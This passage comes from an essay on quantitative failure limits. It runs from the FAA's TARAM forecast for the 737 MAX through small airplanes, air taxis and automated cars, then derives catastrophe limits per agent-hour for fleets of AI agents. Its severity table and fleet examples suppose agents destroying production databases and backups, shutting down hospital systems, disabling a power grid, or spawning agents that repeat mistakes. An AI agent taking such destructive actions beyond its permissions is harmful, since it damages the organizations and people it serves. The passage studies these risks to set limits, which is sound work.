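The individual guideline protects people who fly on a small fleet with a dangerous fault, where few deaths would be expected simply because few airplanes are flying. According to the 2011 handbook, the average risk of death on a US airliner was on the order of 10^-8 per hour, so the 10^-7 guideline is about ten times that average.

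Unlike the certification limit, the fleet guideline becomes stricter as the fleet grows. A fault that destroys an airplane and everyone on it once in a billion hours reaches the guideline of 0.02 weighted events after 20 million hours. Lloyd and Tye's fleet of 100 airplanes would fly only 9 million hours in 30 years, so the fault would stay within the guideline. The A320 family flies 20 million hours in less than a year. If the fault appeared there with 30 years of flying still to come, the fleet risk would be more than 40 times the guideline. A failure condition can therefore satisfy the certification limit and still need correcting once engineers find it in service. The FAA tells its engineers not to use TARAM to validate or invalidate a certification, so the two standards can remain inconsistent.

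### The forecast for the 737 MAX

The FAA finished a TARAM analysis of the 737 MAX on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, it forecast more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if nobody changed MCAS, the software that had pushed the airplane's nose down. The forecast covered a fleet of 4,800 airplanes over 30 years. That is about 190 deaths per crash, including five people on the ground for every hundred on board.

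The number of crashes implies a rate per flight hour. The committee does not give the hours each airplane would fly, so the calculation needs an assumption. At 3,000 hours a year,

4,800 airplanes × 30 years × 3,000 hours = 432 million hours

15 crashes ÷ 432 million hours = 3.5 × 10^-8 per hour

This rate is 35 times the certification limit of 10^-9. Using the world average of 2,550 annual flying hours raises it to 4.1 × 10^-8, and assuming a service life of 45 years instead of 30 lowers it to 2.3 × 10^-8, so no plausible choice of hours or service life brings it close to the limit. Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, made the same comparison at a hearing in December 2019, saying that the assumed crew performance "certainly did not meet FAA's criteria of 10 to the minus 9" (*The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

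The forecast is also high compared with the crash rate of the airplane the MAX replaced. At 2.4 hours per flight, it means one MCAS crash in about 12 million flights. The previous 737 model had one fatal crash in 10 million flights from all causes, according to Boeing data in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, so MCAS alone would have nearly doubled that rate.

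The forecast took into account the November 2018 directive, which told pilots how to respond to an MCAS malfunction, and assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to do so. If every such failure led to a crash, the 15 forecast crashes imply about 1,500 malfunctions over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every 290,000 flight hours.

### Why the airplanes kept flying

The FAA's guidelines led to different conclusions for the fleet and for a single passenger. Over the life of the fleet, the 2,900 deaths were nearly a thousand times the current draft's guideline of three, and the 15 crashes were 750 times the 2011 guideline of 0.02 weighted events, so the fault clearly needed a mandatory correction. But a passenger's risk of 3.5 × 10^-8 per hour was only about a third of the value that identifies an unsafe condition, and a thirtieth of the value for urgent action.

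The FAA expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019, and most of the 4,800 airplanes did not yet exist. In March 2019 there were 387, and Boeing had been delivering about 30 a month. At that pace, an average of 400 airplanes would have flown for seven and a half months, or 250 of the 144,000 airplane-years in the forecast. The expected toll for this period is then 0.026 crashes and five deaths. This result does not depend on the assumed 3,000 hours a year per airplane, because the hours cancel out.

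Five deaths is somewhat more than the guideline of three for a correction period, but a 45-year life would reduce the figure to 3.4. The FAA may also have counted airplanes and time differently. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own TARAM analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the timetable for the software was "fully consistent" with the process. The same plan would have far exceeded the draft's stricter guideline of one death, which was meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident. The 2011 values that the National Academies reproduce do not include that guideline.

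FAA officials explained the decision in similar terms. Ali Bahrami, then the agency's head of aviation safety, agreed in an interview with the House Transportation Committee that the FAA had decided the redesign could wait. He said pilots were part of the system and the FAA relied on them to do certain things. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, said the analysis had helped determine how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) quotes a written statement in which the agency played down the importance of the analysis and said it had used the report to validate its decision to issue the directive.

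Dickson also told the committee that the FAA had not really known the root cause at the time. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known after the Lion Air accident that a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down, and had decided on a design change when it issued the directive. The second account fits the analysis better, because the analysis was about that same fault.

The Ethiopian Airlines airplane crashed on 10 March 2019, 97 days after the FAA finished the forecast. The MAX fleet had flown about 90 airplane-years in that time, so the forecast implied 0.009 expected crashes, or a chance of less than one in a hundred. It also implied about 0.9 MCAS malfunctions, and there was one, so the assumed frequency of the fault was at least reasonable. The crash could have been very bad luck, but a more likely explanation is that the forecast was wrong to assume the crew had a 99 percent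 chance of surviving a malfunction.

The FAA had little reason to expect such good performance. Of the two crews that had faced the fault before the directive, one had crashed, so the forecast assumed the directive would make crews about fifty times less likely to fail. The House Transportation Committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

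The next table repeats the calculation with other failure rates and leaves every other input alone.

| Crews who fail to respond | Crash rate per hour | Expected deaths by July 2019 | Chance of a crash by 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 3.5 × 10^-8 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5 × 10^-7 | 50 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 × 10^-6 | 250 | 37% |

At one in ten, the expected deaths far exceed the guideline for the correction period. At one in two, the individual risk also passes 10^-6 per hour, the level at which the FAA advises keeping passenger flights to a minimum. Seeing all three rows would have made the board's decision in December 2018 much harder.

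Even then, no result would have grounded the airplane automatically. The National Academies explain that only the administrator can ground it, and that engineers do not and should not have a numerical threshold for doing so. It is therefore important for the administrator to see the analysis. Bahrami told the committee that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA refused to tell the committee which officials had known about it. On 11 March, the day after the second crash, the FAA issued a notice that allowed the MAX to keep flying. By the next day, authorities in at least ten countries had grounded it. The FAA followed on 13 March, and told FlightGlobal that another TARAM analysis, completed on 12 March, supported the decision.

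### What the National Academies criticized

The National Academies considered TARAM's basic structure reasonable, including its risk measures and the way it traces a fault step by step to an accident. They mainly criticized the numbers engineers put into it.

They found that the FAA compared a single estimate with each guideline without considering how uncertain it was. The handbook and training materials contained almost nothing about uncertainty. Engineers sometimes tried different assumptions and showed the results to the board, but the process did not require it. The MAX forecast shows why this matters, since a guideline of three deaths is of little use when the estimate could plausibly be 5 or 250.

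The data were also old or incomplete. The accident rates behind the guidelines came from 2002 to 2006, and the FAA had not updated the handbook in a decade. The agency's main system for sharing safety data did not cover airlines' operations worldwide. That is a serious gap for a method that forecasts risk for a worldwide fleet, especially since both MAX crashes happened outside the United States. Engineers could also wait months for data they had requested.

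The third criticism was that the FAA generally relied on expert opinion for probabilities and consequences. Few people could check those opinions, because the engineer who had developed TARAM had recently retired, leaving the agency with one specialist in the method.

The draft revision of the handbook addresses some of this. It recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values, including for human reliability, when uncertainty is large or the result is above two-thirds of a guideline. It also recommends that engineers state how confident they are and check whether the same inputs would have correctly predicted past accidents. But these are only recommendations, and the board would still compare a best estimate with the guideline. The draft also warns against setting every input to its worst value at once. That advice is sensible, and following it would not have hidden the problem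 with the MAX, because changing one input was enough to reveal it.

The 2011 handbook argued that the guideline values matched earlier safety decisions and accident rates, but the FAA now says only that they reflect its risk-management policies "to the extent possible". The revision's capacitor example wrongly gives 400 days as the time until the risk reaches the guideline. The example's inputs give about 4,800 days.

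The published revision has a placeholder instead of an issue date, and the policy statement that would cancel the 2011 version is marked as a draft. The statement cites the FAA's 2024 certification circular, so the FAA probably wrote it at least two years after the National Academies' review.

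## Deriving different limits for small airplanes, air taxis and automated cars

Regulators use the same formula for small airplanes as for airliners, but the limit is a thousand times looser because small airplanes crash much more often and have fewer systems whose failure can be fatal. For air taxis and automated cars, regulators relied more on comparisons with existing transport and on what the public expects.

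### Small airplanes

The derivation for small airplanes appears in the FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011). It starts from single-engine airplanes weighing under 6,000 pounds, which had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. Accident databases suggested that systems caused about 10 percent of these accidents, and the FAA assumed from service history that such an airplane has about ten catastrophic failure conditions:

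10^-4 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10^-6 per flight hour

The higher accident rate loosens this limit by a factor of 100 compared with the one for airliners, and the shorter list of conditions loosens it by another factor of 10. The systems' share is the same in both derivations.

The FAA used accidents in poor visibility because the dangerous system failures on these airplanes mostly affected the main flight instruments in cloud, where a pilot cannot rely on looking out of the window. The FAA does not say whether the 10,000 hours include flying in clear weather. If they do not, the accident rate for all flying would be lower than 10^-4, and a limit based on it would be stricter.

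The 10^-6 figure applies only to the lightest and simplest of four airplane classes. The last column gives the software level for a main system whose failure could be catastrophic.

| Class | Typical airplane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 10^-6 | C |
| II | Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 10^-7 | C |
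| III | Over 6,000 pounds | 10^-5 | 10^-7 | 10^-8 | B |
| IV | Commuter airplane | 10^-5 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 | A |

The limit for minor failures is 10^-3 in every class, and no single failure may be catastrophic in any class. The FAA says the limits are stricter for heavier airplanes because their accident rate is lower, but does not give that rate. If ten catastrophic failure conditions together caused 10 percent of fatal accidents, the Class III limit would correspond to one fatal accident per million hours. The FAA also adjusts for the number of conditions, which it does not do for airliners, so an airplane with considerably more than ten catastrophic failure conditions may need a limit between those of two classes.

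The rule for small airplanes also requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", but here the phrase means 10^-6 per flight hour, a much looser limit. If a popular type has 10,000 airplanes and each flies 100 hours a year, a failure condition at this limit will occur about once a year.

### How a stricter limit could cause more crashes

The FAA introduced the four classes in 1999 to get more safety equipment into small airplanes. Most accidents in these airplanes result from pilots' decisions, often made when the pilot has lost track of the terrain or weather or is overloaded. Terrain warnings, moving maps and weather displays can help. But the FAA argues that equipment built to a single strict standard would be too expensive for many owners, who would then fly without it.

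Suppose, for illustration, that a type of airplane has one fatal accident every 10,000 hours. A new display prevents a tenth of these accidents, but its own failures cause one every million hours. It prevents 10^-5 fatal accidents per hour and adds 10^-6, so a fleet flying a million hours a year has nine fewer a year. If the display had to meet a limit of 10^-9 per hour and nobody could afford it, the fleet would get none of this benefit.

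The argument works only because small airplanes crash so often. Airliners now have about 5 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per hour, so a display that added 10^-6 per hour would make them about 20 times more dangerous, even if it prevented a tenth of the existing accidents.

The FAA's evidence comes from Capstone, a program in Alaska that demonstrated new cockpit electronics. The FAA cites a study that found a significant safety benefit and fewer accidents, and says the installations would have been too costly without the four classes. This is good evidence that the equipment improves safety but weaker evidence for the particular limits, since owners might have been able to afford the same displays under a limit of 10^-7.

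According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, the limits are also looser because society tolerates more frequent crashes among small aircraft. The FAA's derivation includes this tolerance indirectly, by starting from the accident rate that small airplanes already had.

### Air taxis

Air taxis that take off and land vertically are about the size of small airplanes, but EASA holds those that carry paying passengers to the airliner limit. EASA issued its first rules for air taxis in July 2019. The rules define two categories (Tauszig, 2024, *Special Condition VTOL*). The Enhanced category covers aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas such as cities. The Basic category covers other uses, such as private flying and surveys outside those areas.

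| Passengers | EASA limit for small airplanes | Air taxi designs, Basic | Air taxi designs, Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 10^-6 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 |
| 2–6 | 10^-7 | 10^-8 | 10^-9 |
| 7–9 | 10^-8 | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |

The Basic limits are ten times stricter than those for small airplanes because the flight controls and propulsion are so different from those of the airplanes the older limits were written for. EASA based the Enhanced limits mainly on public expectations. In a survey it commissioned of 4,000 European residents, 37 percent put safety among their top three concerns, more than chose any other. The study recommended that air taxis be as safe as current aviation for both passengers and people on the ground. EASA therefore gives each paying passenger the same protection, however many others are on board.

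On an airliner, a failure that kills one person can be classed as hazardous, with a limit of 10^-7. EASA's *Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2021) classes a single death, including that of someone on the ground, as catastrophic in the Enhanced category, which makes the limit a hundred times stricter. EASA cites the "high number of operations anticipated" and the public's safety expectations as its reasons.

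In EASA's *SC-VTOL-01 Comment Response Document*, Airbus also supported the strict limits. It argued that the looser limits for small airplanes suit aircraft that fly from airport to airport at high altitude and can glide if their engines fail, whereas air taxis would fly intensively and very low over cities.

If 10,000 air taxis each flew 2,000 hours a year in 15-minute trips, they would make 80 million flights, more than twice as many as the world's large jets made in 2025. If each air taxi had a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour, the fleet would have about two catastrophic failures a year. At 10^-7 per flight hour, the limit for a small airplane with two to six passengers, the fleet would have about 200 a year.

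### How safe 10^-9 makes an air taxi

EASA also compared air taxis with other ways of making the same journey. Tauszig reports the results as deaths per billion passenger-kilometers.

| Mode of transport | Deaths per billion passenger-kilometers |
|---|---|
| Air taxi in a city, limit of 10^-7 | 83 |
| Powered two-wheeler | 37 |
| Air taxi in a city, limit of 10^-8 | 8.3 |
| Car | 2.7 |
| Air taxi in a city, limit of 10^-9 | 0.83 |
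| Bus or coach | 0.23 |
| Train | 0.10 |
| Airline | 0.06 |

The number of seats does not affect these results, because an aircraft with twice as many passengers has twice as many deaths per crash but also covers twice as many passenger-kilometers. The size of the fleet cancels out in the same way.

The figures for air taxis match a simple calculation. A hundred failure conditions, each with a probability of 10^-9 per hour and each killing everyone on board, give a passenger a 10^-7 chance of dying per hour. At an average speed of 120 kilometers per hour, that is 0.83 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers. At an airliner's speed of about 800 kilometers per hour, the same hourly risk would give 0.125. An air taxi that meets the airliner limit is therefore more dangerous per kilometer because it is slower.

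The comparison with cars is also too favorable to air taxis, because the air taxi figures include only random system failures, while those for cars, buses, trains and airlines include every cause of death. Tauszig notes that operational causes are considered to raise the risk of conventional aircraft to about ten times the risk from system failures alone. If the same were true of air taxis, a city flight would have about 8.3 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers, three times the figure for a car.

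Matching the airline figure of 0.06 would require a limit of about 7 × 10^-11, even counting only system failures. Tauszig agrees that a stricter limit would be desirable but says that 10^-9 is the state of the art and that smaller probabilities are difficult to analyze. EASA therefore chose the strictest limit it thought manufacturers could work with, but that limit did not meet the public's expectation. EASA also requires manufacturers of Enhanced aircraft to monitor important parts in service, to check whether they fail as rarely as the safety assessment assumed.

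### Automated vehicles

In a footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission suggests an "indicative" criterion of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation for allowing automated vehicles onto the market. The regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a parking facility. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that their vehicles present no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

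The Commission bases the figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, but the footnote does not include the calculation. As a rough check, EASA's figure of 2.7 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers in cars gives a risk of death of 10^-7 per hour at an average speed of 37 kilometers per hour. The criterion therefore allows about the same risk as ordinary driving, although EASA's figure covers only people in the car and the Commission's may also include pedestrians and cyclists.

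The Commission did not set aside a share for systems, and there would be little reason to do so for a driverless vehicle. Most of the 90 percent that the airliner derivation leaves out involves people, especially pilots. In an automated vehicle, software makes the driver's decisions, so bad ones have to count. The regulation covers failures to detect something on the road, even when no part is broken.

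The criterion also applies to the total risk and doesn't divide it among failure conditions. If a manufacturer split 10^-7 equally among a hundred kinds of failure, each would get 10^-9, the same number as in aviation. But the Commission's figure is a rate of deaths, while the aviation limit is a rate of occurrences. A failure that kills 20 people on an automated bus would count as much toward the Commission's total as 20 failures that each kill one person.

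An average for all roads may be too lenient for a particular service. Suppose human drivers cause 3 × 10^-8 deaths per hour on the slow city streets where an automated taxi operates. A taxi that just met a limit of 10^-7 per hour would be more than three times as dangerous as the drivers it replaced. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manual driving in similar services and situations, so it would rule this taxi out.

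### A fleet of one million automated vehicles

The number of deaths the criterion allows depends heavily on how much the vehicles drive. The table shows the expected deaths for a million vehicles at exactly 10^-7.

| Daily use per vehicle | Fleet hours per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, like a private car | 365 million | 37 |
| 10 hours, like a taxi | 3.65 billion | 365 |
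| 20 hours | 7.3 billion | 730 |

A fleet of a million automated taxis could therefore be involved in one death a day and still meet the criterion, as long as human drivers would have caused as many deaths over the same hours. The criterion requires only that the automated fleet not make the roads more dangerous.

The criterion is easier to check than an aviation limit, but a manufacturer still could not check it before selling its vehicles. By the 3/n rule, it would need 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take a hundred test vehicles 34 years of running day and night. A million taxis would drive that many hours in three days, but if their true death rate were 10^-7 per hour, about three people would die in that time.

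The Commission therefore relies on several kinds of evidence. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, test the vehicle in important traffic situations and check whether its simulations are credible. Manufacturers must also report data from vehicles in use. Some requirements do not depend on probabilities. For example, at speeds up to 60 kilometers per hour, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace.

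The EU also capped production at 1,500 fully automated vehicles per model per year, with a review of the cap due by July 2024 (*General Safety regulations Factsheet*, 2022). If a manufacturer added 1,500 taxis at the start of each year and each drove ten hours a day, the fleet would reach a total of 30 million hours during its third year.

### Which inputs changed the limits

The table compares the four cases. The last column assumes that every failure condition is exactly at its limit and kills everyone on board.

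| Vehicle | Starting point | Share for systems | Number of conditions | Limit per hour | Hourly risk to one occupant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 10^-6 severe accidents per hour | 10% | 100 | 10^-9 per condition | 10^-7 |
| Class I small airplane | 10^-4 fatal accidents per hour | 10% | 10 | 10^-6 per condition | 10^-5 |
| Air taxi with paying passengers | Public expectations and limits for existing aircraft | Not used | Not used; 100 assumed here | 10^-9 per condition | 10^-7 |
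| Automated car in the EU, one occupant | Deaths on EU roads | All causes | Not divided | 10^-7 deaths | At most 10^-7 |

The baseline accident rate was the main reason that airliners and small airplanes got different limits. For air taxis, public expectations mattered more than the accident rate. Based on their size, most air taxis would have had limits between 10^-7 and 10^-8, even after EASA adjusted for new technology.

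The number of people on board affects the limits less consistently. In the Basic category, the limit is a hundred times stricter for seven passengers than for one, although a crash kills at most a few times as many people. The limits therefore allow a higher risk for a person flying alone. EASA removed this difference for paying passengers, perhaps because people who buy a ticket do not expect their safety to depend on the number of seats.

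None of the calculations includes fleet size, although EASA considered expected traffic when it classed a single death as catastrophic, and the EU limited production. At 10^-7 per hour, a fleet of 1,500 automated taxis driving ten hours a day would be involved in about one death every two years. For a million taxis to have no more deaths than that, the rate would have to be about 1.5 × 10^-10 per hour, almost 700 times lower.

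## Working out a limit for a fleet of AI agents

Deriving a failure limit for AI agents requires choosing a unit of exposure, defining the fleet, sorting failures by severity, setting a tolerable rate and dividing it among failure conditions. Aviation regulators had made these choices for airliners by the 1980s. Nobody has settled them for AI agents, but companies now publish enough about how they use agents to attempt the calculation.

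### Hours, tasks or actions

An agent's exposure could mean the hours it runs, the tasks it takes on or the actions it performs, such as running a command or sending an email. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, whose figures allow a rough conversion between these units.

Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screened more than a billion decisions by agents that month. August has 744 hours, so the agents ran for about 22 million agent-hours. If both figures cover the same agents, they made about 45 decisions per agent-hour.

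Tasks are harder to count. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) reports that a second monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that this is one or two in every thousand transcripts. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, averaging only three to six minutes of agent time each. Many of them probably record a small job that one agent handed to another, so a transcript is not the same as a task.

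Agent-hours are easy to count, but the amount of work in an hour varies. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times faster (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). If the risk of each action stays the same, an agent in fast mode fails 2.5 times as often per hour, although the risk for a given amount of work is unchanged. An agent that waits an hour for a program to finish adds an hour of exposure but almost no risk.

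A failure limit per task would set the same allowed chance of failure for short and long tasks, even though their lengths vary widely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the median stretch of work between a person's instruction and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, about sixty times the median.

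Counting failures per action can miss those that arise from a combination of actions. An agent may read a customer's record and later post a message on a public website, and only the two steps together are a data leak. Anthropic has this problem with its own data, because it can study single actions by its customers' agents but has no reliable way to link them into sessions. A limit per action also favors agents that take more steps. If two agents fail equally often per task, the one that needs twenty steps has half the failure rate per action of the one that needs ten.

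Agent-hours are probably the best default unit of exposure, because a company can calculate them from the number of agents running. For a failure tied to one kind of action, such as deleting a database, the rate per such action is more informative, just as a rate per landing is for a fault in an automatic landing system.

### One set of weights or one product

All airplanes of a type share a design, and all copies of a model share its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. A fleet defined by its weights therefore includes every copy with the same built-in flaws, which matters when one fault affects many agents at once. But the harm a flaw can do depends on how the model is used, and the same model may summarize email in one product and control equipment in another. A fleet defined as one product, with its own tools, permissions and human checks, contains agents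 that can cause similar harm.

Neither the developer nor its customers can do the whole calculation alone. Anthropic's models run in the agents of thousands of customers. Anthropic can measure this exposure, but it cannot list all the failure conditions because it has limited visibility into how customers build their agents. A customer knows what its own agent can access but not how much the same model runs elsewhere.

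A narrow definition of the fleet also permits more accidents. If a regulator tolerated one catastrophe a century from each product, and ten products used the same model, it would tolerate one a decade from that model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue more generally that a risk limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. Their example is US rocket launches. Regulators once set a separate limit of 3 × 10^-5 for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced these with one limit of 10^-4 for all three, about the sum of the old limits.

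Successive versions of a model cause a similar problem. An airliner type flies for decades, but AI companies often replace a model within a year or so. If each version counts as a new fleet, perhaps no version will run long enough for a rare failure to become likely, yet the failures of all the versions add up. A yearly allowance that covers a model and its successors, and that the developer divides among products, would avoid this.

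The agents in a single product can have more exposure than a large company's internal agents. An Anthropic study found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. A million such users would spend about a billion hours a year with a product, four times as many hours as Anthropic's internal platform ran at its August size. Agent-hours could be higher, since one person can run several agents at once, or lower, since an agent often waits for its user.

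### From a lost file to mass harm

The aviation classes describe harm to an airplane and the people in it. The table shows a proposed version for agents, which follows aviation's rule that each class may occur a hundred times as often as the next more serious one. It has a fifth class because an agent could cause far more harm than the loss of one airplane. The last column shows the resulting limits if the fleet may cause one catastrophe a century.

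| Class | Harm | Example | Events allowed in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | One person loses a little time | An agent deletes a file, and the user restores it from a backup | 10,000 a year |
| Major | One person or team loses work for good | An agent deletes the only copy of a month's work | 100 a year |
| Hazardous | Grave damage to an organization, or a serious injury | An agent destroys a company's production database, the live records on which it runs, along with the backups | 1 a year |
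| Catastrophic | Several deaths, or the loss of a service on which lives depend | An agent shuts down a hospital's systems | 1 in 100 years |
| Mass harm | Hundreds of deaths or more | An agent disables a national power grid | 1 in 10,000 years or fewer |

The hundredfold steps may not suit the less serious classes. If 30,000 agents run all year, a limit of 10,000 minor failures allows one per 26,000 agent-hours. At that rate, one agent could lose and recover one file in three years of continuous work. Few employers hold their staff to such a strict standard. Regulators could relax the minor limit considerably without changing the others.

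A failure should be classed by its worst plausible effect, given the permissions the agent actually has. A command that deletes a test database is minor, but the same command is hazardous if the agent has the password to the live one. The classification should also not rely too much on people to respond correctly, as Boeing's rating of MCAS did.

An airliner's size limits how many people one crash can kill. An agent has no such ceiling, because it can repeat a mistake on thousands of computers or start other agents that repeat it. This affects how quickly the limit should fall as harm grows. Suppose a regulator lets events that kill at least N people happen c ÷ N times a year, where c is a constant. Tenfold more deaths then require a tenfold lower frequency, and expected deaths per year from events between two sizes are

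expected deaths = c × ln(larger toll ÷ smaller toll)

Events that kill 10 to 100 people and events that kill 100 to 1,000 both contribute 2.3c. For tolls between 1 and 400, roughly the range for a large airliner, the total is about 6c. If the worst case is the death of all eight billion or so people in the world, the total is almost 23c, nearly four times as much, and most of it comes from events worse than any plane crash. To keep those events from making up most of the total, the limit has to fall faster than the death toll rises. Alternatively, developers can cap the death toll by limiting how many machines or how much money one agent can control. This is probably the better approach, since nobody can verify a limit for events that should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

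### Three ways to set the tolerable rate

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries usually set an acceptable risk by looking at the risks people already accept, by copying another industry or by weighing costs against benefits. The result of copying depends heavily on which industry is copied, because limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year. For AI agents, three methods seem practical: a human baseline, a fixed number of events a year, and a comparison of costs and benefits.

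A human baseline is the rate at which people cause the same harm when they do the same work. The European Commission's figure for automated vehicles works roughly this way. Suppose, for illustration, that system administrators irrecoverably destroy a production database once in five million working hours, or 2 × 10^-7 per hour. Thirty thousand agents running continuously work as many hours as about 131,000 full-time employees, so at the human rate they would destroy about 53 databases a year. If an agent does three hours of human work in one hour, the same baseline allows it three times as many failures per hour.

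This method suits ordinary harm, because customers already accept it from human staff. It fails when the fleet can do things no person could. For harm that AI only makes more common, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the increase that AI causes, but they note that it is unclear whether the starting level should include AI systems already in use. If it includes the systems that competitors are expected to release, each company could justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

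A fixed limit on events per year protects society rather than the individual customer. The allowed rate per hour then depends on the size of the fleet, so the limit resembles aviation's definition of "extremely improbable". Both the number of events and the period over which to count harm are matters of judgment. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but warn that this period would leave out the development of a biological weapon, which may take several years. Separate allowances for each company would add up, as would separate allowances for each product.

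Weighing costs against benefits can lead to a much stricter limit, depending on how cheap safeguards are. Suppose a destroyed database costs $10 million and a safeguard costs one cent per agent-hour and prevents nine such losses out of ten. The safeguard pays for itself if the rate without it is above

$0.01 ÷ (0.9 × $10,000,000) = 1.1 × 10^-9 per agent-hour

For a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the same safeguard pays for itself at any rate above about 10^-14. This method is the only one of the three that accounts for the cost of prevention, but it requires a price for every harm and benefit. International shipping rules use a ratio of benefit to deaths that regulators took from aviation, where they estimated the benefit from company revenues. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

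The table applies the three methods to destroyed databases in a fleet of 30,000 agents.

| Method | Limit per agent-hour | Events a year | Events a year if the fleet grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline, one in 5 million hours | 2 × 10^-7 | 53 | 530 |
| Fixed number, one a year | 3.8 × 10^-9 | 1 | 1, with a limit ten times stricter |
| Cost against benefit, one-cent safeguard | 1.1 × 10^-9 | 0.3 | 3 |

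A human baseline is reasonable for minor and major failures, which mostly harm customers who chose to use the agent. For catastrophes, a fixed limit makes more sense, because the victims may never have used the agent and gain nothing from the extra hours a larger fleet works. A cost-benefit analysis can then show whether a fleet that meets its limit should do better. British nuclear regulators also combine a limit with a duty to improve. They treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 10^-4 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 10^-6 as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

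### The limit for 30,000 agents

When the starting point is a number of events, the airliner formula becomes

limit for one failure condition = tolerable catastrophes per year ÷ (agent-hours per year × number of failure conditions)

The formula omits the share for systems because an agent's bad decisions have to count, as an automated vehicle's do. Regulators would have to restore the share if they wanted the allowance to include accidents in which a person deliberately misused an agent.

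If Anthropic's 30,000 agents kept up the August level, they would run for 30,000 × 8,760 = 263 million agent-hours a year, about nine times as many hours as the A320 family flies in a year. In seven and a half years, they would run for as many hours as jet airliners have ever flown.

Suppose the agents had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the airliner limit:

263,000,000 hours × 100 × 10^-9 = 26 catastrophes a year

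This would be one every two weeks from a single company's internal work. To reduce it to one a century, each condition would need a limit of

0.01 ÷ (263,000,000 × 100) = 3.8 × 10^-13 per agent-hour

which is about 2,600 times stricter than the airliner limit. At 45 decisions per hour, it is about 8 × 10^-15 per decision.

These results show what the airliner limit would permit and are not a forecast. The hundred conditions come from airliners, and that number may be far from right for agents, which can do many more kinds of things. With a thousand conditions, the limit would be 3.8 × 10^-14. A better count of conditions would need a list of the ways an agent could cause a catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organizations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

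A regulator could avoid the problem by setting a single total of 3.8 × 10^-11 for all catastrophic failures, as the European Commission did for automated vehicles. But the designers of any one safeguard, such as a filter on the commands an agent may run, would then have no target of their own. Aviation solved this difficulty with fixed shares.

### How growth tightens the limit

If the tolerable number of catastrophes stays the same, the limit has to fall in proportion as the fleet grows.

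| Agents running at once | Agent-hours per year | Catastrophes a year with 100 conditions at 10^-9 | Limit per condition for one a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26 million | 2.6 | 3.8 × 10^-12 |
| 30,000 | 263 million | 26 | 3.8 × 10^-13 |
| 300,000 | 2.6 billion | 263 | 3.8 × 10^-14 |
| 3 million | 26 billion | 2,630 | 3.8 × 10^-15 |

Fleets are growing quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that total usage was rising rapidly. Suppose a fleet of 30,000 agents doubles every year for ten years. Its total exposure is then 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 times that of the first year, and half of it falls in the last year. If regulators calculated the limit from the first year and kept it, the expected number of catastrophes over the decade would be about ten instead of 0.1. A limit that allowed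 for the growth from the start would be 3.7 × 10^-15, about a hundred times stricter.

Aviation can use a fixed limit partly because manufacturers need years to build thousands of airplanes. A company can start another hundred thousand agents as soon as it has the computers to run them. An agent limit therefore needs either regular recalculation or a cap on fleet size, like the EU's cap on the production of automated vehicles.

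The same formula, turned around, gives the size of the cap:

permitted agent-hours per year = tolerable catastrophes per year ÷ catastrophe rate per agent-hour

Here the rate is the total for all failure conditions. The table assumes that regulators tolerate one catastrophe a century.

| Total catastrophe rate per agent-hour | Permitted agent-hours per year | Agents running nonstop |
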